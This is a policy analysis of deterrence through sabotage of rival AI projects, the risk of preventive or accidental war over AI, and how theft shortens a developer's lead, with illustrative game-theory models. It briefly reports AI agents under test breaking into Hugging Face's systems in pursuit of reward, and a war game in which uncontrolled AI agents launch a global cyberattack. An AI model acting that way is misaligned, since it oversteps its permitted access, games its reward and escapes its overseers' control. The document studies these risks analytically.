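Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. When they wrote in September 2025, the comparison showed that governments do attack projects they fear. It now supports their case less well. The threat of attack did not persuade Iran to give up enrichment, and in May 2026 American intelligence agencies still thought the attacks had delayed the programme by only about six months. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to deter the attackers, whereas the United States and China do.

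### Could a government see the danger coming?

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that governments are likely to misjudge a rival's progress in both directions. American agencies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and mistake this for a dash to superintelligence, or they might miss a new model design that put China far ahead.

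Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to count. Better algorithms and more efficient use of data can matter as much, but satellites can't photograph them. Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. AI development is also spread over many companies, with at least a dozen building frontier models in the United States alone. Arnold thinks China can monitor its rival more easily because American laboratories are more open and less secure, although Chinese developers reveal a good deal when they release their models openly.

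A rival may also lie about its progress, because under MAIM a country that is ahead has a reason to look as though it is behind. Evidence of slow progress is therefore not very reassuring. A rival may find it hard to tell whether a country is spying to measure its progress or to steal its work, and may respond to either with more secrecy.

A foreign agency would have to judge from a distance what a rival's models could do, and even a well-placed spy in the laboratory might not know enough to help. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), which examines MAIM against the standard theory of deterrence, David Abecassis points out that developers themselves can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. They can also make a finished model much more capable with further training or better tools.

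Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years, which gives rivals a chance to notice and act. They also argue that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is a fair defence of trying to manage the danger, but in making it they concede the critics' worry that frightened governments may strike too early or at the wrong target.

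Their remedy is inspections, which states would demand from each other by threatening sabotage. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can convincingly threaten to punish a forbidden project only if it can detect the project, and it would need the inspections to do that. He thinks the state would have to threaten other targets, such as harmless AI projects or things unrelated to AI, and that governments would have reason to resist such blackmail. But states may not need inspections to make a first, limited demand, because ordinary espionage requires nobody's permission and might reveal enough to support one.

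### False alarms and missed projects

Suppose a government watches 100 large AI projects in a rival country, two of which are secretly bidding for dominance. Its analysts flag about 90 per cent of dangerous projects and, by mistake, about 5 per cent of harmless ones. On average, they would flag 1.8 of the two dangerous projects and 4.9 of the 98 harmless ones. If the government attacked every flagged project, 73 per cent of its targets would be harmless. If the analysts' errors were independent, the government would also have a 19 per cent chance of missing at least one dangerous project.

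The analysts could demand more evidence or less. The error rates below are all invented, but they show what each choice would cost.

| Evidence needed for an alarm | Dangerous projects flagged | Harmless projects flagged | Share of attacks that hit harmless projects | Chance of missing a dangerous project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any suspicious sign | 99% | 20% | 91% | 2% |
| Moderate evidence | 90% | 5% | 73% | 19% |
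| Strong evidence | 60% | 0.5% | 29% | 64% |
| Moderate evidence from two independent sources | 81% | 0.25% | 13% | 34% |

Many alarms are false because dangerous projects are rare. If b is the share of projects that are dangerous, s the chance that analysts flag a dangerous one and f the chance that they flag a harmless one, the share of alarms that are false is f(1 − b)/(f(1 − b) + sb). With b at 2 per cent, even a small f makes many of the alarms false. If half the projects were dangerous, with s and f unchanged, only about 5 per cent of alarms would be false.

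A frightened government might knowingly accept many false alarms. If it thinks that being dominated by a rival would be ten times as bad as the consequences of an attack, and that the attack would work, attacking seems worthwhile once the chance of danger passes 10 per cent. At that threshold, up to nine in ten attacks could be mistakes. Arnold describes how this could become self-reinforcing, because each government fears that the other will attack if it suspects a breakthrough, and so has a reason to attack first.

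Inspections would be valuable because, as the last row of the table shows, a second independent source removes most of the false alarms and causes relatively few dangerous projects to be missed. But getting a second source takes time, and a very fast breakthrough might not leave enough. Mistakes are also less serious when the response is mild. A mistaken cyberattack that delays a developer by a week is far less likely to start a war than a mistaken missile strike. This is a good reason to start at the bottom of the escalation ladder, as Hendrycks and Khoja recommend.

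### Where would the line be?

Hendrycks has proposed a red line under which rivals would respond with sabotage once thousands of AI systems were doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis thinks this is about as late as anyone could react. The same systems might write ordinary software one week and design a weapon against nuclear forces soon after.

He also doubts that anyone could say when a project had crossed the line. Each new model speeds up its developer's research a little more, so a country could approach full automation in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. A narrower line would also be hard to draw, because a model that is better at programming is usually also better at helping to build the next model. A rule against models that can help build their successors would therefore restrict a great deal of ordinary AI development.

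Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need a precise red line. American generals have indicated that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure. Nobody knows how destructive the attack would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test it. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft and drones near NATO countries. Russia doesn't know exactly what would lead those countries to shoot one down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew they never would. If two governments still misunderstood each other, one could use a small act of sabotage to show the other that it had gone too far.

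These examples show that a state can be vague about how much it will tolerate, but they are less helpful when the state can't measure the activity. Everyone notices when a power grid fails, and radar can track an aircraft. In contrast, mostly only people inside a company know how much of its research AI does.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at the concentration of chips in data centres. Other countries could monitor these more easily and would have more time to respond. But everyone would also have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, or wait longer for them. Governments might find an early line harder to agree on than a late one, since they would have to accept this loss while the danger still seemed remote.

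### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Wildeford and Delaney argue that the biggest problem with threatening sabotage is that the target can deter it in turn. They cite the first Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy, under which the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. They might also be too unsure of either outcome to act.

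Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They think a state would be most likely to take such a risk if its rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly.

Hendrycks and Khoja think less has to change than the critics suppose. Spy agencies and military hackers already have the job of watching rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it, so they could begin without a new theory of superintelligence. Attitudes can also shift, as they did toward mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. A government that escalated one step at a time would show at each step that it was serious.

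Delaney's list of what China might do includes some measures that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out. Short of missile strikes, China could assassinate leading researchers. At the extreme, it could set off nuclear weapons high above the United States. The electromagnetic pulse would damage power grids and electronics and might delay AI by years. He thinks China is much less likely to use the gravest measures than the mildest. This is a problem for MAIM because the attacks a rival could most credibly threaten would delay an AI project the least.

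The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, in a commentary that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, called the threat to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say the bid for total power is the coercive act, and that sabotaging it would be self-defence. Each government would probably adopt whichever view suited it. At present most people consider training an AI model normal and attacking a data centre outrageous, so a state that struck first would find it hard to justify the attack, and might find it impossible if it had been wrong about the project.

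Some American proposals would make such attacks less credible. *AI Security Priorities* recommends a detailed, mostly classified plan for responding to sabotage of American AI, along with a short public warning that is deliberately less specific. MAIM's defenders also rely on ambiguity, but they want China to be able to threaten American projects, while this proposal is meant to make China afraid to do so.

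### Would the threat be enough?

Theorists distinguish between deterrence by denial, which means convincing a rival that it would fail, and deterrence by punishment, which means convincing it that it would be worse off even if it succeeded. MAIM begins as deterrence by denial, because the sabotage targets the project itself. Abecassis doubts that this would be enough to deter a rival. He expects sabotage to slow a project but not stop it, and a delay is a minor setback for a government that hopes to dominate the world or fears that someone else will.

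He describes two war games about AI in which the players running the United States and China often sabotaged each other in secret. Both countries kept developing AI, but more slowly than before. He had not seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt AI development in any game, though he admits the sample is small. Players in a game also have less to lose than governments.

Rehman and colleagues made a related objection. They argued that a government loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it may as well try to build superintelligence.

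A government that cares only about the average outcome, and gains nothing by stopping, will go ahead with its project whenever pV is greater than C, where p is the chance of finishing despite sabotage, V is the value of winning and C is the cost of the project. If it thinks winning is worth 100 times what the project costs, its rivals must push p below 1 per cent to deter it. Sabotage that fails one time in 20 would not be enough, because it leaves p at 5 per cent.

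Rivals can also threaten to do other damage. If the expected harm from retaliation and war is E, the government goes ahead only if pV exceeds C + E. A large E can deter even a confident government, but it does so by threatening punishment. Abecassis reaches the same conclusion and warns that this kind of deterrence carries a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

The calculation leaves out two considerations that favour MAIM. Leaders often dislike risk, so they may refuse a gamble that looks good on average. The value of stopping also depends on what the rival does, because a government that stops may end up dominated by a rival that carries on, but not by one that stops too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour mutual deterrence partly because it slows both sides down, whereas a race speeds both up. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack American projects, it would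 probably also accept limits on its own in exchange for an American slowdown.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a government that raced anyway. That government would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might avoid fully automated research because rivals had singled out that kind of research for attack. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know that warnings would not stop it. They hope these effects would keep the peace for some years, until states could verify each other's promises. This claim is more modest, and easier to defend, than the claim that no government would dare to race.

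Delaney gives rough probabilities for each step of the argument. He puts the chance that China will expect to lose its power if the United States alone has superintelligence at 70 per cent. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent. These figures are personal judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. If each were 80 per cent, the result would be 51 per cent, and if each were 50 per cent, it would be 12.5 per cent.

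Delaney says that whether anyone should want MAIM to succeed depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe if they have more time, and how much one minds sharing the future with China. Someone might accept a risk of missile strikes to get a long pause if they think safety research is nearly hopeless without one, but not if they think the research is going well.

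Two of the three RAND critics, Mazarr and Mueller, would rather make the race less frightening than rely on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making American AI better able to withstand attacks.

### What the events of 2026 did to the premises

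Recent evidence makes intelligence recursion look more plausible than it did when Hendrycks and colleagues wrote. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure is rough. Rendall and colleagues also think AI may already be in the early stages of speeding up its own development, because programming agents have become so important to the engineers who build it.

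The same figures make the red line look harder to use. The share rose over six months with no obvious point at which a rival should have acted, and 26 per cent is still far from full automation. Foreign governments could see the figure only because Anthropic chose to publish it. A developer that expected sabotage at, say, 80 per cent would have a strong reason to stop publishing well before then.

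There is also more evidence now to support the fear of losing control. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite this among the evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. The incident did not come close to threatening another country's survival, but it gives governments a reason beyond thought experiments to believe that a foreign developer might fail to control its systems.

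The wars in the Gulf and Ukraine support the premise that data centres are easy to damage and slow to repair. The UAE plans to spread out its giant AI campus and put some of it underground, which suggests that owners will not follow the advice to leave their sites exposed in order to maintain MAIM. Ukraine struck data centres inside Russia even though Russia has nuclear weapons. But the two countries were already at war, so the strikes are weak evidence of what China or the United States would do in peacetime.

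There is less evidence that either government holds the beliefs MAIM depends on. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that officials may worry more about a decisive strategic advantage as AI advances, even if nobody knows whether one is possible. American policy has so far been too inconsistent to show much conviction, since Washington has loosened some chip controls on China while tightening others. According to Delaney, influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence.

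## How likely is a war over AI?

A government could start a war deliberately to stop a rival's AI project while it still can, or two governments could go to war by mistake after misreading a cyberattack. Most of the research concerns the deliberate kind, called preventive war.

### Why a weakening state might fight now

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments can usually both do better by agreeing to roughly the outcome a war would have produced. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to agree. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 to each of them, and the winner of a war would take all of it. State A would win with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself. War is then worth 0.5 to A (0.6 − 0.1) and 0.3 to B (0.4 − 0.1), so any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 and B the rest leaves both better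 off than fighting.

Fearon gave two main reasons why states fail to reach such deals. Governments hide or exaggerate their strength, so they may disagree about who would win. They also can't always credibly promise to keep a deal, because no higher authority will enforce it.

A state can start a preventive war because its rival cannot make binding promises. In 1914 German generals feared that Russia, which was enlarging its army and building railways towards the German border, would be too strong to fight by about 1917. Russia could have promised to leave Germany alone, but it could not guarantee that it would keep the promise once it was stronger.

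In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell showed that a shift in power can lead to war even if each side knows everything about the other's strength and aims. The rising state can keep the peace with a series of small concessions if power shifts slowly. But if the shift is large and fast, everything it could hand over today may be worth less than what the declining state expects to lose later.

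In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest apply this reasoning to AI. They call an American attempt to threaten another country's survival with an AI-enabled decisive strategic advantage "trampling". A government that feared this might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent it. An American promise not to trample anyone would be hard to believe, because the loss of money or reputation from breaking it, which seems serious today, might look trivial to a country that AI had made overwhelmingly powerful. Intentions can also change when a new president takes office or the current one finds that domination has become easy.

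The theory fits the fear of domination much better than the fear of an uncontrolled system. If both governments believed that a system would escape control and kill everyone, the government building it would have its own reason to stop. One would attack the other over this danger only if they disagreed about it, and better evidence might settle that disagreement.

### When would an attack pay?

A simple illustrative condition shows how the main considerations fit together. Suppose the dispute is worth 1 today and w over all the years to come. The declining state would win a war today with probability p. If it waits, its chance of winning falls by d to p − d, and it can expect only that share of the future stake. An attack would bring it losses of c and have probability q of halting the rival's project, which would prevent the fall.

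To test whether any deal could keep the peace, suppose the rival offers the whole of today's stake. Waiting is then worth 1 + w(p − d). Attacking is worth p − c + w(p − d) + qwd, because it has a chance q of saving the future loss wd. Attacking is the better choice if

q × w × d > 1 − p + c.

The left side is the future loss the attack is expected to prevent, and the right side is what the state gives up today by fighting instead of accepting the offer.

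With p = 0.6, d = 0.5, w = 5 and q = 0.5, the left side is 1.25. If a conventional war costs 0.3, the right side is 0.7, so the declining state attacks even though its rival has offered everything it can today. If a nuclear war costs 3, the right side is 3.4, so the declining state does better by waiting. These numbers vary in the table to represent different beliefs.

| Belief | Numbers changed | Left side | Right side | Does attacking pay? |
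|---|---|---|---|---|
| The war would be conventional | None | 1.25 | 0.7 | Yes |
| The war would be nuclear | c = 3 | 1.25 | 3.4 | No |
| Nuclear deterrence will survive AI, so the shift is small | d = 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.7 | No |
| The attack will probably only delay the rival | q = 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | No |
| The war would be nuclear, but the future matters far more than the present | c = 3, w = 20 | 5 | 3.4 | Yes |

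A government would not know beforehand whether a war would stay conventional. If the chance of nuclear war is r, the expected loss is 0.3 + 2.7r, and attacking is worthwhile if r is below about 20 per cent. If the loss from a nuclear war were 30 times today's stake, which may be more realistic, r would have to be below 2 per cent. Leaders' confidence that they could keep a war limited may therefore matter as much as what they think of AI.

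The condition compares an attack only with doing nothing. A real government could also steal the rival's work, cut off its supply of chips or quietly sabotage its project, and lose much less than it would by attacking. A government that expected to catch up would have less to fear from waiting.

### Preventing a monopoly or preserving one

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They assumed that AI would keep progressing rapidly towards AGI.

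Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists the considerations on which their analysis rests: the expected shift in power (d in the condition above), the effectiveness (q) and cost (c) of different ways to stop it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The condition leaves out the last of these, but a government that expects to fight its rival eventually gains less by postponing the war.

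Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and found that a state was more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The final version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps this finding but applies it to "preventive attacks", which can include strikes that do not lead to war.

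One reason for this finding is that the country that is behind, though it has more to fear, has to act on a forecast to prevent a monopoly, whereas a country that already has AGI knows what AGI can do. Another is that AGI might give that country better weapons, which would raise p and lower c. With p = 0.9 and c = 0.1, the right side of the condition falls to 0.2, and an attack is worthwhile even with a one-in-ten chance of halting the rival. This result no longer holds if the rival can still retaliate with nuclear weapons, because with c = 3 the right side is 3.1.

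The closest precedent is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. It did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly. One reason was probably that a war would have been hard to win. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and the following year the Harmon report, an American military study, concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not by themselves make the Soviet Union surrender. American intelligence also expected the monopoly to last several years longer than it did. A country that could use its AGI to disarm its rival easily, and knew that the rival was weeks behind, would be much more tempted to attack.

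According to the RAND analysis that Clark quotes, the danger of war is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and also think that change will be rapid and that whoever gets AGI first will keep the lead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, countries that are behind can expect to catch up.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for government advisers. Telling leaders how powerful AI might become would help them prepare for it, but would also give them more reason to attack. But leaving them ignorant would be a poor way to keep the peace, because several American developers say openly that they are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly everything.

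### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman see a much greater risk of war, but only if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and governments understand this. They take both premises from supporters of an American race to superintelligence and do not defend them. The "trap" in their title is that the premises used to justify racing also give a rival a reason to attack.

The threat of nuclear retaliation might deter an attack on the United States. Katzke and Futerman accept that full nuclear retaliation would be about as bad for the attacker as letting the United States build superintelligence. But they think the attacker might hope to keep the war limited, by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons to destroy just enough data centres and chip factories to remove the American lead. An attack is more tempting if it seems unlikely to bring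 nuclear retaliation.

Nuclear powers have fought each other without using their nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan fought a limited war in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999 and exchanged air and missile strikes in May 2025. But in both conflicts, each side could stop fighting without expecting the other to dominate it permanently. An attack on a superintelligence project would be harder to keep limited if both governments believed the outcome would decide their survival.

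Katzke and Futerman argue that a country would have to escape three dangers to win anything worth having. The first is war. A country that avoided war might still lose control of its AI system. If it kept control, the few people in charge of the system could gain more power than any democracy could check.

They therefore call the race a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each government would prefer that both held back, and races only because it fears that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does. For example, a government in a trust dilemma might value mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, a race between both at 1, and holding back alone at 0. It then does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is less than 50 per cent likely to be racing.

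If racing alone were worth 4, the same government would race whatever it expected its rival to do. So the argument depends on convincing governments that a lone winner would not benefit from winning. Leaders who were confident that they could control the system and survive any attack on it would not see a trust dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is compatible with Burdette and Demelash's. Katzke and Futerman describe what would follow if leaders held certain beliefs, but the likelihood of war also depends on whether leaders will hold them. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that leaders come to believe in a decisive advantage, a 30 per cent chance that they then attack, and a 30 per cent chance that the attack leads to war. The risk of war is then about 1 per cent. If the first chance is 80 per cent instead, the risk is about 7 per cent.

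### How sure would leaders have to be?

Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on track to get one, or that the United States would use it to trample others. They add that a rival might expect an American lead to be temporary.

These doubts reduce d, the expected fall in the condition above. If a conventional war means a loss of 0.3 and the other numbers are unchanged, attacking is better than not attacking only if d is more than 0.28. A government that fears a fall of 0.5 would therefore have to be more than 56 per cent sure of it. If it thought each of the three things 80 per cent likely given the ones before, it would be only 51 per cent sure, too little to justify an attack.

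A RAND paper whose abstract appears in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* argues that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, because AGI could prove so consequential. But uncertainty might also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger they can't measure.

Two contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows what the other has, so a fast and open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because it leads companies and governments to cut corners. He also warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought its rival was close to neutralising its nuclear weapons.

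Powell's theory supports Brundage more than it supports Kreps, since a fast shift leaves the rising state little time to make concessions. Kreps has a point that a fast race also leaves a rival less time to plan an attack. But her argument depends on openness, and governments that fear theft or sabotage have good reason to be secretive.

A rival might feel threatened even if the American government had no AI project. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers regarded Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. DeepMind developed the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Delaney treats the United States as a single decision-maker partly because he expects the government to take a more active role if China begins sabotaging American projects.

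The probabilities Delaney gives in his analysis of deterrence imply a roughly 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China will seriously sabotage American AI and the United States will not back down. That is the most dangerous outcome in his analysis, but it would not necessarily lead to war, because the United States might retaliate in kind, or repair the damage and carry on.

War games offer some evidence about how people behave once they accept the game's premises. In a role-playing game about the AI race, governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The game's designers said they had grown more concerned about this over time.

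*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise called "Two Moonshots", in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers. Those who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. This fits RAND's view that leaders' beliefs matter most. However, the designers of such games start them with a crisis, so the games can't show how often one would arise.

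Game theory gives similarly mixed results. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a model in which sabotage is each side's best choice whatever the other does, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that both sides share, such as misuse or systems that pursue the wrong goals. The results depend on the value the model assigns to each outcome, and the two governments would disagree about those values.

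In *Destined for War* (2017), the political scientist Graham Allison counted 16 rivalries between a rising and an established power over the past 500 years, 12 of which ended in war. Historians dispute his choice of cases. Neither of his two cases since 1945, one of which is the Cold War, ended in war, and nuclear weapons are probably an important reason.

### War by mistake

Two governments can also go to war because both expect to win. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 70 per cent and B puts its own at 60 per cent. The two add up to 130 per cent, so at least one government is too optimistic. In Fearon's model, they can still find a deal that both prefer to war if their combined costs of fighting exceed the extra 30 per cent, measured as a share of the value of what they are fighting over. If war would cost each of them only 10 per cent of that value, no such deal exists.

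AI could make such disagreements more common because a rival's progress is hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues add that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival's hackers had already compromised its forces. The rival would know, but could not prove its strength without giving the government a chance to remove the malicious code.

Cyber intrusions are also easy to misread. The political scientist Ben Buchanan argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that a state that finds intruders in an important network can't be sure whether they came to spy or to prepare an attack, because both start with a break-in. A government that breaks into a rival's AI company just to measure its progress could therefore look like a saboteur.

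The victim may also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into American military computers. Some officials suspected Iraq, but investigators traced the attacks to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. In 2018, hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with a program that contained false clues pointing to North Korea. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

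An attack on an AI project might look like the start of a larger war if the armed forces also used the project's computers. A strike meant only to interrupt a training run in a commercial data centre could cut off AI that commanders relied on. The nuclear policy researcher James Acton made a similar argument about military communications in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). Many satellites and radars support both conventional and nuclear forces, so an enemy that attacks them to win a conventional battle may seem to be preparing a nuclear strike.

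AI systems that act without orders would make it even harder to work out who was responsible for an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* series includes an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", in which participants played American security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack. Nobody knew at first who was behind it, but it turned out to come from AI agents that no one controlled. Participants found that they needed to establish the source before they could shape an international response.

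In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which shows that part of this scenario is realistic. Both companies are based in the United States, and the break-in does not appear to have caused a dispute between governments. If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe that an American company had simply lost control of its system. The American government might have struggled to prove this without revealing how the system worked.

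Automation could leave officials less time to correct such mistakes. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Several governments have since given assurances that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to this. They cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system meant to ensure a nuclear launch even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. They also suggest that automation may appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

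The same researchers acknowledge that AI could also make war less likely. It could give governments better information, help them monitor arms control and help them correct for fear or anger in a crisis. It might let them make binding commitments, which would remove the main cause of preventive war in Powell's theory. But each side would first have to trust the system that enforced these commitments, which might be no easier than trusting the other government.

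### Taiwan and smaller wars

The United States and China could also go to war over something else, with AI making the crisis worse. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, describes a tabletop exercise about AI-related cyberattacks during a crisis over Taiwan. The exercise treats AI as a weapon in the crisis, not its cause. *Red Kraken* recommends further exercises that vary how much warning the defenders get, the order of the attacks and the risk of escalation.

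AI could still affect when such a war began. China's leaders would have a reason to move against Taiwan sooner if they expected AI to strengthen American forces more than their own, and a reason to wait if they expected to catch up or pull ahead. Taiwan's chip factories give China and the United States more to gain or lose. A government already on alert would also be more likely to interpret an unexplained failure at a data centre as an attack.

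A war that starts over Taiwan seems more plausible than a deliberate attack on an AI project during peacetime. The dispute already exists, both armed forces prepare to fight over it, and neither government would need to believe in superintelligence to go to war. Such a war could still spread to data centres and chip factories.

Smaller wars might also make a war between great powers more likely. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) considers several ways this could happen, such as making the great powers feel more threatened, giving their leaders less time to decide, and weakening norms against certain attacks. It does not estimate the risk of a great-power war.

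The attacks on data centres in the Gulf and Ukraine may have weakened such a norm. A government that wanted to strike a rival's data centre could now point to recent examples, which would have been hard to find in 2021. But they all come from wars that were already under way.

Even a low yearly risk of war could add up if the rivalry lasts. A 1 per cent chance each year, from any cause, comes to nearly 10 per cent over a decade.

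## How do theft and the threat of attack change the race itself?

A developer that is well ahead of its rivals can hold back a model it thinks is unsafe and still stay ahead. Theft shortens the lead, and even the fear of theft or attack can make a developer hurry. How much this matters depends on how large the lead is.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most published estimates compare open models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. They also give a rough idea of China's position, because the strongest open models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that, since January, the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

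Epoch used an index that combines results from many tests. For each day, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The gap grows to six months if the open model must score higher than the leading model, not just within the margin of error. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days after Kimi K2.6 and scored 159.4.

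| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber tasks only | 6 to 7 months |

AISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It performed about as well as an American model from February 2026 on short cyber tasks, and about as well as one from November 2025 on long simulated attacks. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber abilities of any open model when it came out, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The October figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

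The real gap may be larger. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* argues that the gap is almost twice what public tests show, which would turn four months into nearly eight. American developers also keep some of their best models unreleased. But these figures would also miss a secret Chinese project, and if distillation has helped Chinese developers catch up, the gap already reflects some copying.

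### What theft does to a lead

Suppose an American developer is six months ahead of a Chinese rival and plans to stop for three months to check its new model for dangerous behaviour. If the rival carries on at the same pace, the developer will still be three months ahead when it resumes. But if the rival steals the model's weights just before the pause, cutting the lead to one month, the developer will resume two months behind.

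| What happens | Lead before the pause | Length of the pause | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months ahead |
| Theft, and the developer keeps to its plan | 1 month | 3 months | 2 months behind |
| Theft, and the developer shortens the pause | 1 month | 1 month | Level |
| Theft, and the developer cancels the pause | 1 month | None | 1 month ahead |

A developer that discovered its model weights had been stolen would probably shorten its safety checks, so it might keep its lead but with a less safe model. A pause in development makes stolen weights more useful, because they normally go out of date within months but stay current during the pause.

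The example may exaggerate the damage, because the rival also needs chips and skilled engineers to improve the stolen model. If it could improve the model only half as fast, it would be about two weeks ahead after the pause instead of two months. The American developer could also continue some of its research during the pause.

Theft doesn't have to succeed to affect the race. If a developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that someone has copied its weights, it must accept a 30 per cent chance that a three-month pause will put it behind.

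### Would a secure lead buy time for safety?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for protecting the American lead in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wanted American laboratories to be much more secure, partly to stop China from stealing their work. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he argued that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". In his view, the United States could use part of its lead for safety research while AI was improving fastest, then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

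He is right up to a point, because a developer with six months to spare can do more checking than one with a single month. But the developer also has to be willing to use the time. Rendall and colleagues say that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would pursue the goals its makers intended. They also point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help someone become a dictator in the United States.

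Aschenbrenner's plan also requires China to let the United States get far ahead. Katzke and Futerman argue that if China didn't attack because it still expected to win, the race would be too close for the United States to spare any time for safety. They assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, but Aschenbrenner assumes this too.

Supporters of racing also argue that safety research needs the most advanced models, both to study and to use as researchers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubles the speed of development, the next generation of models replaces each one in half the time, so researchers would get less safety work done at each level of ability. Tests that reveal a danger are also of little use unless the developer can then hold the model back. A secure lead would make that easier, but it wouldn't make up for the lost time if the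 developer used the lead only to go faster.

### A model in which information is dangerous

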